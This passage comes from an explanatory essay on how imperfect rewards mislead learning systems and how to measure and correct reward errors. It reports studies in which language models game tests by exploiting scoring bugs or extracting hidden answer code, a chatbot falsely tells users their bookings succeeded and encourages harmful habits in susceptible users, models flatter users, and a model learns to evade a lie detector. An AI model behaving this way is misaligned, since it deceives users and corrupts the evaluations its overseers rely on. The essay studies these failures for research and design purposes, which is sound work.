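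Manheim and Garrabrant's older classification comes closer to separating cases by intent. It divides Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, into four mechanisms. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them, the measure may differ from the goal, its relationship to the goal may change at extreme values, it may have no causal link to the goal, or an adversary may game it. Only the last involves somebody trying to raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left that mechanism out of its experiments because the language models of the time were not capable enough to game the measure.

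### Why selection can look like intent

Training keeps whatever scored well and discards the rest, so it ends with what a cunning agent would have picked, whether or not anything in the system represents an intent to game the score. The coaching app only compared two averages, but it settled on the discount message, as a manager who wanted inflated figures would have.

A hypothetical example shows how to look for the difference. Before training, a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 are right, 10 are wrong but pass the tests, and 40 fail. Suppose training makes both kinds of passing program more common by the same factor until none fail. Of 100 programs, about 83 are now right and 17 are wrong but pass. Wrong programs make up one in six of those that pass, the same share as before training, so the two-thirds rise in their number does not by itself show that the model has learned to fool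 the tests.

If the model had learned to exploit the tests, the share would have grown. Even that growth would not establish deliberate gaming, because reward can make a habit more common without the model knowing that the habit is wrong. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that training selected existing mistakes, that it taught exploitation, and that the model knew its behavior was wrong.

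### Leaky code tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the difference between selection and exploitation on tests that developers use. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026, but Zhang fixed the main comparison and its success criterion before running the main experiment.

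Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 tasks with GRPO for 400 steps. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. The two sets were otherwise the same, and each had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

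The models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75. But the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, so the reward overstated the models' ability without visibly reducing it.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because training raised the held-out score by only about two points in either set of runs. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

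### What the leaked reward paid for

A *rewarded false positive* in this study is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Some of these programs are correct and fail only because the extra tests also contain mistakes. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs, using written rules that a human approved. Of these, 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit.

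This figure comes from an exploratory analysis and depends heavily on the rules. It fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang added reasons to excuse a program. Two earlier attempts to check a small sample by hand had failed, one because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on defects in the tests. Still, each revision could only lower the share, so the process did not favour a high figure.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

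| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded false positives that were truly wrong code | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Correlation between leaks found before training and false positives during it | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positives as a share of rewarded programs over 400 steps | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |

The correlations come from a check Zhang ran before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The tasks with high shares were largely the ones where training later rewarded false positives. In the Qwen runs, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks the check had marked as leaky, and 2.1% on the rest.

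### Selection or exploitation?

If training had taught the models to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have made up a growing share of rewarded programs. In the Qwen runs, their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance can explain. Zhang then ran the other two models for 800 steps and found no clear growth in any of the 12 runs. This is fairly strong evidence against such learning in the DeepSeek model. The Llama runs had less statistical power, with a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

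The mistakes also predated reinforcement learning. Zhang took 11 cases in which trained models kept producing the same wrong output for a task and looked for that output in programs the models had written before that training. Among the earlier programs that wrongly passed the original tests, the same output was at least as common as after training in 9 of the 11 cases, or in 7 when the three models are pooled. In the largest such case, the 55 truly wrong programs were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of hacking found none.

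The way GRPO calculates advantages explains part of this. If a group contains both right and wrong programs that pass, all of them earn the same advantage, so the reward does not favor the wrong ones. But if every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only errors. For example, if two of eight programs pass and both are wrong, each has an advantage of about 1.7. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong. The models could therefore have learned exploitation, but they did not visibly do so over these runs.

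By contrast, the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted could reduce accuracy to almost nothing. One likely reason is that a single keyword earned full reward on every problem in their experiments, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests on one task doesn't help on the next. A leak that worked across many tasks could be much more dangerous than Zhang's results suggest.

The study covers small models, short tasks and brief training, and Zhang limits the claims to those conditions. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than those trained on the extra ones, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite. The preprint is also inconsistent about the 8.82% figure, which it gives as the share of false positives among rewarded programs in one place and among all programs in another. Language models wrote and ran the analysis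 code and drafted the text, while the human author approved the preregistrations and made the rulings in the audit.

### When training does teach exploitation

Other experiments provide loopholes that work more widely. In one coding environment, a model could return an object that counts as equal to any answer. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking in this environment appeared only once the model's answers to direct questions also showed a usable understanding of how the evaluator worked. This looks much more like learned exploitation than Zhang's bugs do. Zhang objects that such a signal can also rise because training selects a tendency the model already had, and that checking for this requires sampling the model before training.

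*Countdown-Code* (2026) looked for the origin of hacking in earlier stages of training. According to Zhang's summary, examples of hacking in the earlier training data led to severe hacking once reinforcement learning began, even in otherwise weak models, and the habit carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task. Reinforcement learning amplified what the models had learned from those examples. The fact that hacking existed before reinforcement learning is therefore a weak defence if an earlier stage of training caused it.

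A comparison of two related models suggests that reinforcement learning can make models exploit loopholes much more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this only suggestive because it covers a single model family.

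### Evidence that a model knows

Gaming is deliberate only if the model knows it is breaking the rules to get a higher score. One way to look for it is to make honest success impossible. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tests that contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by breaking a rule. *Countdown-Code* reports that frontier models cheated in up to 76% of cases on ImpossibleBench's realistic variants. A weak test that fails to separate correct programs from wrong ones cannot explain these passes, because no correct program can pass. A misunderstanding could still explain them if the model takes the tests to be the real instructions.

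Another approach is to forbid the behaviour. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, placed loopholes in text games such as Wordle and automatically recorded whether a model used them. One loophole was a hidden file containing the answer, and another was a bug in the game's source code. Telling the models to follow the rules lowered the hacking rate for all five models in this experiment, and explicitly banning hacking lowered it further, though not to zero. The drop suggests that the models could recognise at least some of these acts as hacks, since otherwise the ban would have made little difference.

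Models also hacked more as the games became harder, which fits the idea that they were choosing between honest play and a shortcut. When models kept their memory from one game of Wordle to the next, those that had hacked once almost always did it again. But the test counts merely opening the hidden file as a hack, so a model that gets stuck and looks through the files may be counted as hacking before it has decided to cheat.

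Models' own statements are more direct evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw several of them exploit bugs in its scoring code or subvert the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. This behaviour fits the definition of deliberate gaming better than anything in Zhang's data. It does not fully prove that the gaming was deliberate, because a model may be able to judge a strategy when asked without that judgement affecting its actions.

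### When the learner changes the reporter

In some systems, an honest person gives a false score because the learner has influenced them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

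A user who rates that reply highly is reporting a good experience and doesn't mean to mislead anyone. The rating is wrong because the chatbot controlled what the user knew, so the user's honest error is also a false report that earned the chatbot reward.

The chatbot can also change what users do. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

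A more troubling result came from a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would have annoyed the other 98%, but the conversations contained clues about each user's character, and the model learned to encourage the susceptible users while advising the others properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

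Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these habits by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and started talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

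Williams and colleagues gave one of the therapy models a private space to reason before it answered. It nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. It rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. Taken at face value, most of this reasoning would not count as deliberate gaming, because the stated aim is to help the user. But written reasoning need not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent. They also did no experiments with real users.

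### The GPT-4o episode

A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

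The model could become more agreeable without any user lying. A thumbs-up can be a truthful report that someone liked an answer and still be a poor measure of whether the answer was good for them. Under OpenAI's explanation, the model didn't need to plan anything either, because the combined reward favored agreement more than the company intended.

The same bias affected the checks before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it. A trial that measures user approval is not an independent check on a model trained to win approval. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

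### How the classification changes a score

An evaluator's decision about whether to call a result cheating can matter more than any other decision in a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

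| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Leaving the cheating out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considers none of the figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

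Even the lowest figure counts any cheating that METR missed as success. The rate may depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it does not measure a fixed trait of the model. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that if a later model showed fewer signs of misbehaviour, it might only have learned to hide them. Cundy and Gleave found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that penalising a model when a detector flags it can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

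## Measuring errors in the reward

A designer cannot tell from the reward alone how often it is wrong, so they have to check a sample of cases in another way. For the coaching app, this means finding out what some users really did during the hours the wristband labelled.

### Checking a classifier against a reference measure

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of hours from the app's normal use.
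2. Obtain a reference measure for each hour. Some users could wear a small camera, for example, and a person could label the footage without knowing the wristband's label.
3. Count how often the two labels agree and disagree.
4. Calculate the error rates, each with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

Suppose a sample of 800 hours gives these counts:

| | Wristband says active | Wristband says idle | Total |
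|---|---|---|---|
| Truly active | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Truly idle | 30 | 570 | 600 |

The wristband recognised 160 of 200 active hours, so its estimated true positive rate is 80%. Its false positive rate is 30/600, or 5%, and Youden's J is 0.75. Another sample would give slightly different rates. For a rate *q* based on *n* hours, the usual 95% interval is

*q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

This gives about 74% to 86% for the true positive rate and 3% to 7% for the false positive rate. The interval for J is about 0.69 to 0.81. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, as though the classifier were perfect. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem. After 573 tests without an error, its upper limit for the error rate is still 0.7%.

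Both formulas assume that the hours are independent, but hours from one person tend to resemble each other. If the 200 active hours come from 20 people with ten hours each, and the correlation between one person's hours is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The interval for the true positive rate then widens to about 69–91%. Adding hours from new people would narrow it faster than adding hours from the same people.

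How the designer picks the hours to check also matters. If the designer checks 100 hours labelled active and 100 labelled idle, but treats them as a random sample, the calculated rates will be wrong. Suppose users are active in 10% of hours. Of every 1,000 hours, the wristband labels 125 active, 80 of them correctly, and 875 idle, 20 of them wrongly. The sample would contain about 64 truly active hours among those labelled active and two among those labelled idle. Calculated directly from these counts, the true positive rate would be 97% and the false positive rate 27%. Weighting each half of the sample by how often the wristband gives that label recovers roughly 80% and 5%. The estimate is still fragile because it depends on the two missed hours, so a sample that tests for misses needs many hours labelled idle.

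*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) sampled by verdict in this way. Its verifiers were programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. The researchers drew 177 answers that their trained models had given, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and one of them judged each answer independently instead of inspecting the programs' code. They traced no case to a faulty program. Even with no wrong answers among the 101 accepted ones, the Wilson interval allows nearly 4% of accepted answers to be wrong.

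### Breaking the error rate down

An overall rate can hide systematic error, so the designer should repeat the calculation for each activity, each action the learner can take and each group of users. Suppose the 200 active hours consist of 130 hours of walking and 70 hours of cycling.

| Activity | Recognised | True positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 118 of 130 | 91% | 86% to 96% |
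| Cycling | 42 of 70 | 60% | 49% to 71% |
| Both | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 86% |

In the earlier example, message B gets a higher measured reward than message A only if the wristband recognises more than about 73% of rides. The whole interval for cycling lies below 73%, so the app would probably learn to send message A, the worse message.

Such a breakdown requires a lot of data. Estimating a true positive rate near 80% to within five points takes about 250 active hours. Two activities, two messages and three age groups make 12 combinations, which together need about 3,000 active hours. If users are active in 10% of hours, a random sample would have to cover about 30,000 hours. A designer who can't collect that much should start with the combinations where an error could change the learner's choice.

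The designer also has to repeat the check as the learner's policy changes. Message C, the suggestion to tidy the kitchen, made the wristband count 40% of inactive users as active. When C makes up 1% of messages, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about ten C messages, and their three or four false positives barely affect the overall rate. Once the app sends mostly C, the error rate from an old validation study no longer applies. Deliberately sampling rare actions would reveal the problem earlier.

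Validation can't detect an error that the classifier and the reference measure share. If a designer checks a wristband against a waist sensor that also misses cycling, both devices record cyclists as idle. When only the reference is wrong, validation counts the error against the classifier, as may have happened when Pesola and colleagues compared a thigh sensor with children's travel logs. Validation also misses cheating that stops when users are being watched. For example, a user who has agreed to wear a camera is unlikely to fake activity by putting the wristband in the dryer.

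### Testing whether a reward changes the reports

To detect strategic reporting, a designer can randomise whether a reward depends on what users report, and compare the reports with a measure that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a random half of the app's users get a discount only if they report activity. The other half get the same discount for any answer, so the amount of money on offer doesn't explain any difference between the groups. The wristband's data can serve as the comparison because it doesn't affect anyone's discount.

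| | Discount for any answer | Discount for reporting activity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who report activity | 46% | 70% | +24 points |
| Users the wristband records as active | 35% | 42.5% | +7.5 points |

The wristband's J is 0.75, so a rise of 7.5 points in its records implies a real rise of 7.5/0.75 = 10 points. The other 14 points of the increase in reports are false. In general,

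increase in false reports = increase in reports − (increase in wristband records / J)

Without the division by J, the estimate would be 16.5 points. The formula assumes that active users always report their activity and that the wristband's error rates are the same in both groups. With 1,000 users in each group and a known J, the 14-point estimate would be uncertain by about five points either way.

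In this example, the discount raised reported exercise by 24 points and actual exercise by 10. A designer who looked only at reports would overestimate its effect on exercise, while one who assumed that the whole increase was lying would miss the real gain.

The test measures only the false reports that the reward adds. If 10% of inactive users in both groups claim exercise out of embarrassment, those claims cancel out. A user who wants the discount may also shake the wristband so that its data match a false report, and the test would then count the shaking as real activity. WalkIT's comparison of paid and unpaid measures had the same weakness.

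With a language model, the designer would have to randomise whole training runs, because every report comes from the same weights. The designer could reward claims of success in one set of runs and ignore them in the other, using hidden tests to measure whether the work succeeded. A single run of each kind would be weak evidence, because disclosure varied a lot among the models that Feng and colleagues trained on the same reward.

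### Biochemical checks

Some behaviours leave a chemical trace that doesn't depend on what a person reports. The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which stays in saliva, blood and urine for several days, so a saliva sample can provide evidence against a smoker's claim to have quit. In 2009, Connor Gorber and colleagues reviewed studies comparing surveys with cotinine tests and found that the surveys tended to understate smoking, by amounts that varied between populations.

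A chemical trace is rarely specific to the target behaviour. Cotinine, which is used to test for smoking, also comes from nicotine patches, and it is no longer detectable two weeks after a cigarette. The trace can also be a noisy measure. In the LowSalt4Life pilot, single urine samples and full 24-hour collections gave different results.

The closest equivalent for exercise is doubly labelled water. A person drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the speed at which these leave the body indicates how much energy the person used over a week or two. This measurement can reveal that a questionnaire overstates activity by hours a day. It can't show whether someone went for a walk after a particular message, so the app can't use it as a reward. People may also answer more honestly when they know a sample will follow, so ordinary reports may be less accurate than a validation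 study suggests.

### Indirect questions

When a behaviour leaves no physical trace, researchers can use a survey that makes an embarrassing answer safe to give. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, which uses a chance event to hide each person's answer but still lets researchers estimate how common the behaviour is.

Suppose the coaching company asks, "Last week, did you report exercise that you hadn't done?" Each user first rolls a die in private. Users who roll a 1 say yes and users who roll a 6 say no, whatever the truth. The rest answer truthfully. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. If a share π of users made a false report, the expected share of yes answers is

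⅔ × π + ⅙

This is the formula for random classifier errors again, with a J of ⅔ and a false positive rate of ⅙. Here, though, the researcher chose the error rates and knows them exactly, so it is easy to estimate π from the share of users who say yes. If 300 of 1,000 users say yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 0.167)/0.667, or 20%.

The privacy protection widens the 95% interval here to about 4.3 points either way, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so the survey needs about three times as many people to be equally precise.

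It also relies on users answering as the die instructs. Some users will say no even after rolling a 1, because saying yes feels like a confession. If 10% of users always say no, the expected share of yes answers falls from 30% to 27% and the estimate falls to 15.5%. With enough such users, the estimate can be negative.

Studies of people whose true answer is already on record conflict on whether randomised response makes people more likely to admit the truth. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) interviewed Dutch people whom the authorities had caught committing benefit fraud. Between a fifth and a quarter admitted it when asked directly. Somewhat under half admitted it with randomised response, so more than half still concealed it. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) interviewed Germans with a criminal conviction and found almost no difference, with just under 60% admitting it under either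 method.

Randomised response estimates the rate of false reports in a group but deliberately hides who lied, so a designer can't use it to correct an individual reward. If enough users take part, it can compare the rates of false reports that follow two different messages. It detects only reports that people know are false. Someone who honestly remembers an hour at the gym as an hour of exercise will answer no when asked whether they misreported.

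### Testing a verifier with known answers

Testing a verifier of mathematical answers takes less human work, because a program can produce answers that are certain to be right without anyone judging them. If the answer key gives ½, then ½ followed by a full stop is also right, and a verifier that rejects it has produced a false negative. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the program's output shows that effect.

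In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used verifiers on rewritten answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Xin made the rewrites by applying 43 transformations to 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from standard collections of mathematics problems. Some transformations preserved the meaning, such as adding a line break or writing a fraction as a decimal. Others changed it, such as adding 1 to the answer, so a verifier that accepted the result gave a proven false positive.

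Two of the four verifiers are configurations of Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX and one that reads only plain expressions. The third tidies up the two answers and compares them as text. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a small tolerance, then symbolic algebra. The table covers rewrites that preserve the meaning and that the verifier claims to handle.

| Verifier | Rewrites tested | Returned a verdict | Accepted, as a share of all rewrites |
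|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Exact, numerical, then symbolic | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

A verifier can fail to return a verdict. The symbolic algebra verifier accepted every correct answer it judged, but it crashed or ran out of time on the other 12.7%. If the training program turns a crash into a reward of 0, a correct answer loses its reward just as it would after a rejection. Crashes can also make the false positive rate misleading, because a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them and so appears to have a rate of 0. Xin therefore reports crashes separately from rejections.

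The spread of about 41 points overstates how much the verifiers differ on the same task. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each verifier only on the forms it nominally supports, so the number of rewrites in the table varies by verifier. Without the synthetic answers, the rates run from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the verifier with symbolic algebra narrowly overtakes the text comparison. The direct comparison of the two Math-Verify configurations is more convincing because both judged the same 31,266 pairs, and they disagreed on 49.9% of them.

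Changes to spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. Accepting these changes would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. But they also made up half of its tests, so their share of the failures partly reflects Xin's choice of tests. The configuration rejected 37.2% of these changes and 37.5% of rewritten sets, such as {1, 2}, so a model that writes many sets would have answers wrongly rejected about as often as one that ends its answers with a full stop.

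Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The verifier with a numerical tolerance accepts any number within 0.01% of the right one, so when the right answer is 1,000,000, anything within 100 earns full reward. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers. Near-miss errors of this kind made training plateau in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, though this one covers a much narrower range.

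Metamorphic testing shows that an error exists but not how often it occurs in training, because a real model doesn't produce the rewrites in the same proportions as the test. Xin calls the measured false negatives a lower bound on those in real outputs. That doesn't follow, since the plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of correct rewrites in the test, while earlier work had found a rate near 38% in real outputs. Xin also didn't train a model, so the effect of these errors on one is unknown.

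A test of the checker can't find a mistake in the answer key, because it assumes the key is correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that every kind of verifier depends on both a checker and a trusted key or test. No test of the checker would have caught Zhu and Kang's wrong keys. For code, Zhang's audit checked the tests themselves. Metamorphic testing covers only the transformations someone thought of, so it might never include the word "python".

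### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which classifies the company's research activities to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index is not a training reward, but like a verifier, it relies on labels assigned by a program, and someone has to measure how often those labels are wrong.

The Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works alone. Anthropic put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5. More than 90%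 was at level 3 or above.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A separate judge keeps a model from grading its own findings, but related models can make the same errors, just as two activity sensors can both miss cycling. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

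The February figure limits how much random error can explain. When J is positive, the observed share can't be lower than the false positive rate. So if the same judge rated both months and made only random errors, it would have wrongly rated less than 1% of other work as level 4, far too little to produce 26%.

Systematic error could produce much of the measured rise. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on how closely a person directed the work, which a written record may not show. Suppose, in an invented example, that Claude led 9% of the work in August and collaborated on 85%, and that the judge labeled one in five collaborative tasks as led by Claude. The Index would show 26% (9% + 17%). If Claude led none of the work in February and collaborated on 4%, the same error rate would give 0.8%. The measured rise would then be nearly three times the real one, with no change in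 the judge. The judge could also mistake work Claude led for collaboration.

Outside reviewers could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing those ratings, and by interviewing the people who did the work. Collaborative tasks would need particular attention. Independent checking had not yet begun when Anthropic published the Index. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such metrics.

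METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published the results in November, separately from that plan. Its main finding is about how fast the models improve, not how much of the work Claude leads, so it doesn't validate the Index's ratings. Scores on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

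The two figures measure different things, since one person can work faster without speeding up the whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers to informal Slack polls very weak evidence, both for this reason and because people had put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had similarly objected to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

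Anthropic's public account of its own progress erred in the opposite direction. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider therefore can't correct such self-reports by assuming that everyone exaggerates. Readers also have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

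*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a lab's research budget goes on capital instead of labour. If the share of work rated as led by Claude rose sharply while researchers spent as many hours as before directing Claude, that would be a reason to check the ratings of individual tasks. It wouldn't prove that Claude had rated them wrongly, because researchers might have used the time they saved to start more projects.

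## Correcting the reward and removing the gain from false reports

A designer who has measured a classifier's error rates can use them to correct the reward. With random errors, the expected observed reward is J × *p* + false positive rate, where *p* is the share of users who exercise and J is Youden's J. Solving for *p* gives

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

The wristband that misses many bicycle rides recorded activity after 39% of A messages and 32.5% of B messages, so the app learned to send A, the walking message. The wristband's J is 0.85 for walking and 0.55 for cycling, and its false positive rate is 0.05 after either message. With separate rates for each message, the correction gives

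A: (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.40

B: (0.325 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.50

These are the true rates, so the app now learns to send B.

Using a single pair of rates for both messages would not have helped, because applying one formula to every message changes the size of the gap between them but not their order. The validation study that pooled all users found a J of 0.68. Dividing both results by that figure gives 50% for A and 40% for B, which is the wrong order.

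A single correction is still useful when errors are random and the reward also depends on something else. With a J of 0.75, the 0.08 deducted for message B was more than its measured advantage of 0.075. The correction restores that advantage to 0.10, so B again has the higher reward.

### The surrogate reward

The app can also correct each label as it arrives. After message A, an "active" label counts as (1 − 0.05)/0.85 = 1.12 and an "idle" label as −0.05/0.85 = −0.06. After message B, the values are 1.73 and −0.09. The extra credit for B makes up for the rides the wristband missed, and the negative values cancel the credit from idle users it counted as active.

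Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, call such a value a *surrogate reward*. They adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from work by Natarajan and colleagues on learning from wrongly labelled examples. Their method also covers rewards with more than two levels. The designer then needs a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true reward turns into each observed one, and inverts it to get the surrogate rewards. For a continuous reward, such as a step count, the designer first divides the range into intervals.

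Wang, Liu and Li prove that Q-learning still finds the best policy with surrogate rewards if the matrix is correct. However, surrogate rewards are noisier, so in the cycling example a standard test would need about 830 sends of each message to detect the difference, compared with 385 if the labels were perfect.

They also tested the method on five Atari games, with three training runs per game. At an error rate of 30%, correcting the rewards with estimated error rates raised the total score by 81%. One game, Carnival, accounts for about 70% of that gain, while the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

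In those runs the algorithm estimated the error rates without a reference measure. It collected many rewards for the same situation and action, treated the most common one as true, and counted how often the others differed. Wang, Liu and Li restrict this technique to problems where the true reward for an action is always the same. It would fail in the coaching app, where 61% of A messages produce an "idle" label. The algorithm would treat "idle" as the true label after every A message and count every "active" label as a false positive.

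Chen and colleagues avoid some of these restrictions by training a second network to predict the reward from the situation and the action, so that similar situations can share data. In tests where the error depended only on the true reward, their methods came within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But the second network also learns only from observed rewards, so detecting that a wristband misses rides still requires a reference measure.

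### Backward and forward corrections for language models

Cai, Wang and colleagues adapt the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their *backward correction* applies the formula above to each answer's reward. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.70. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.90/0.70 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.10/0.70 = −0.14. Right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

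The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. It gives each answer a weight, which tells the training algorithm how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer:

weight of an accepted answer = false negative rate

weight of a rejected answer = false negative rate − 1

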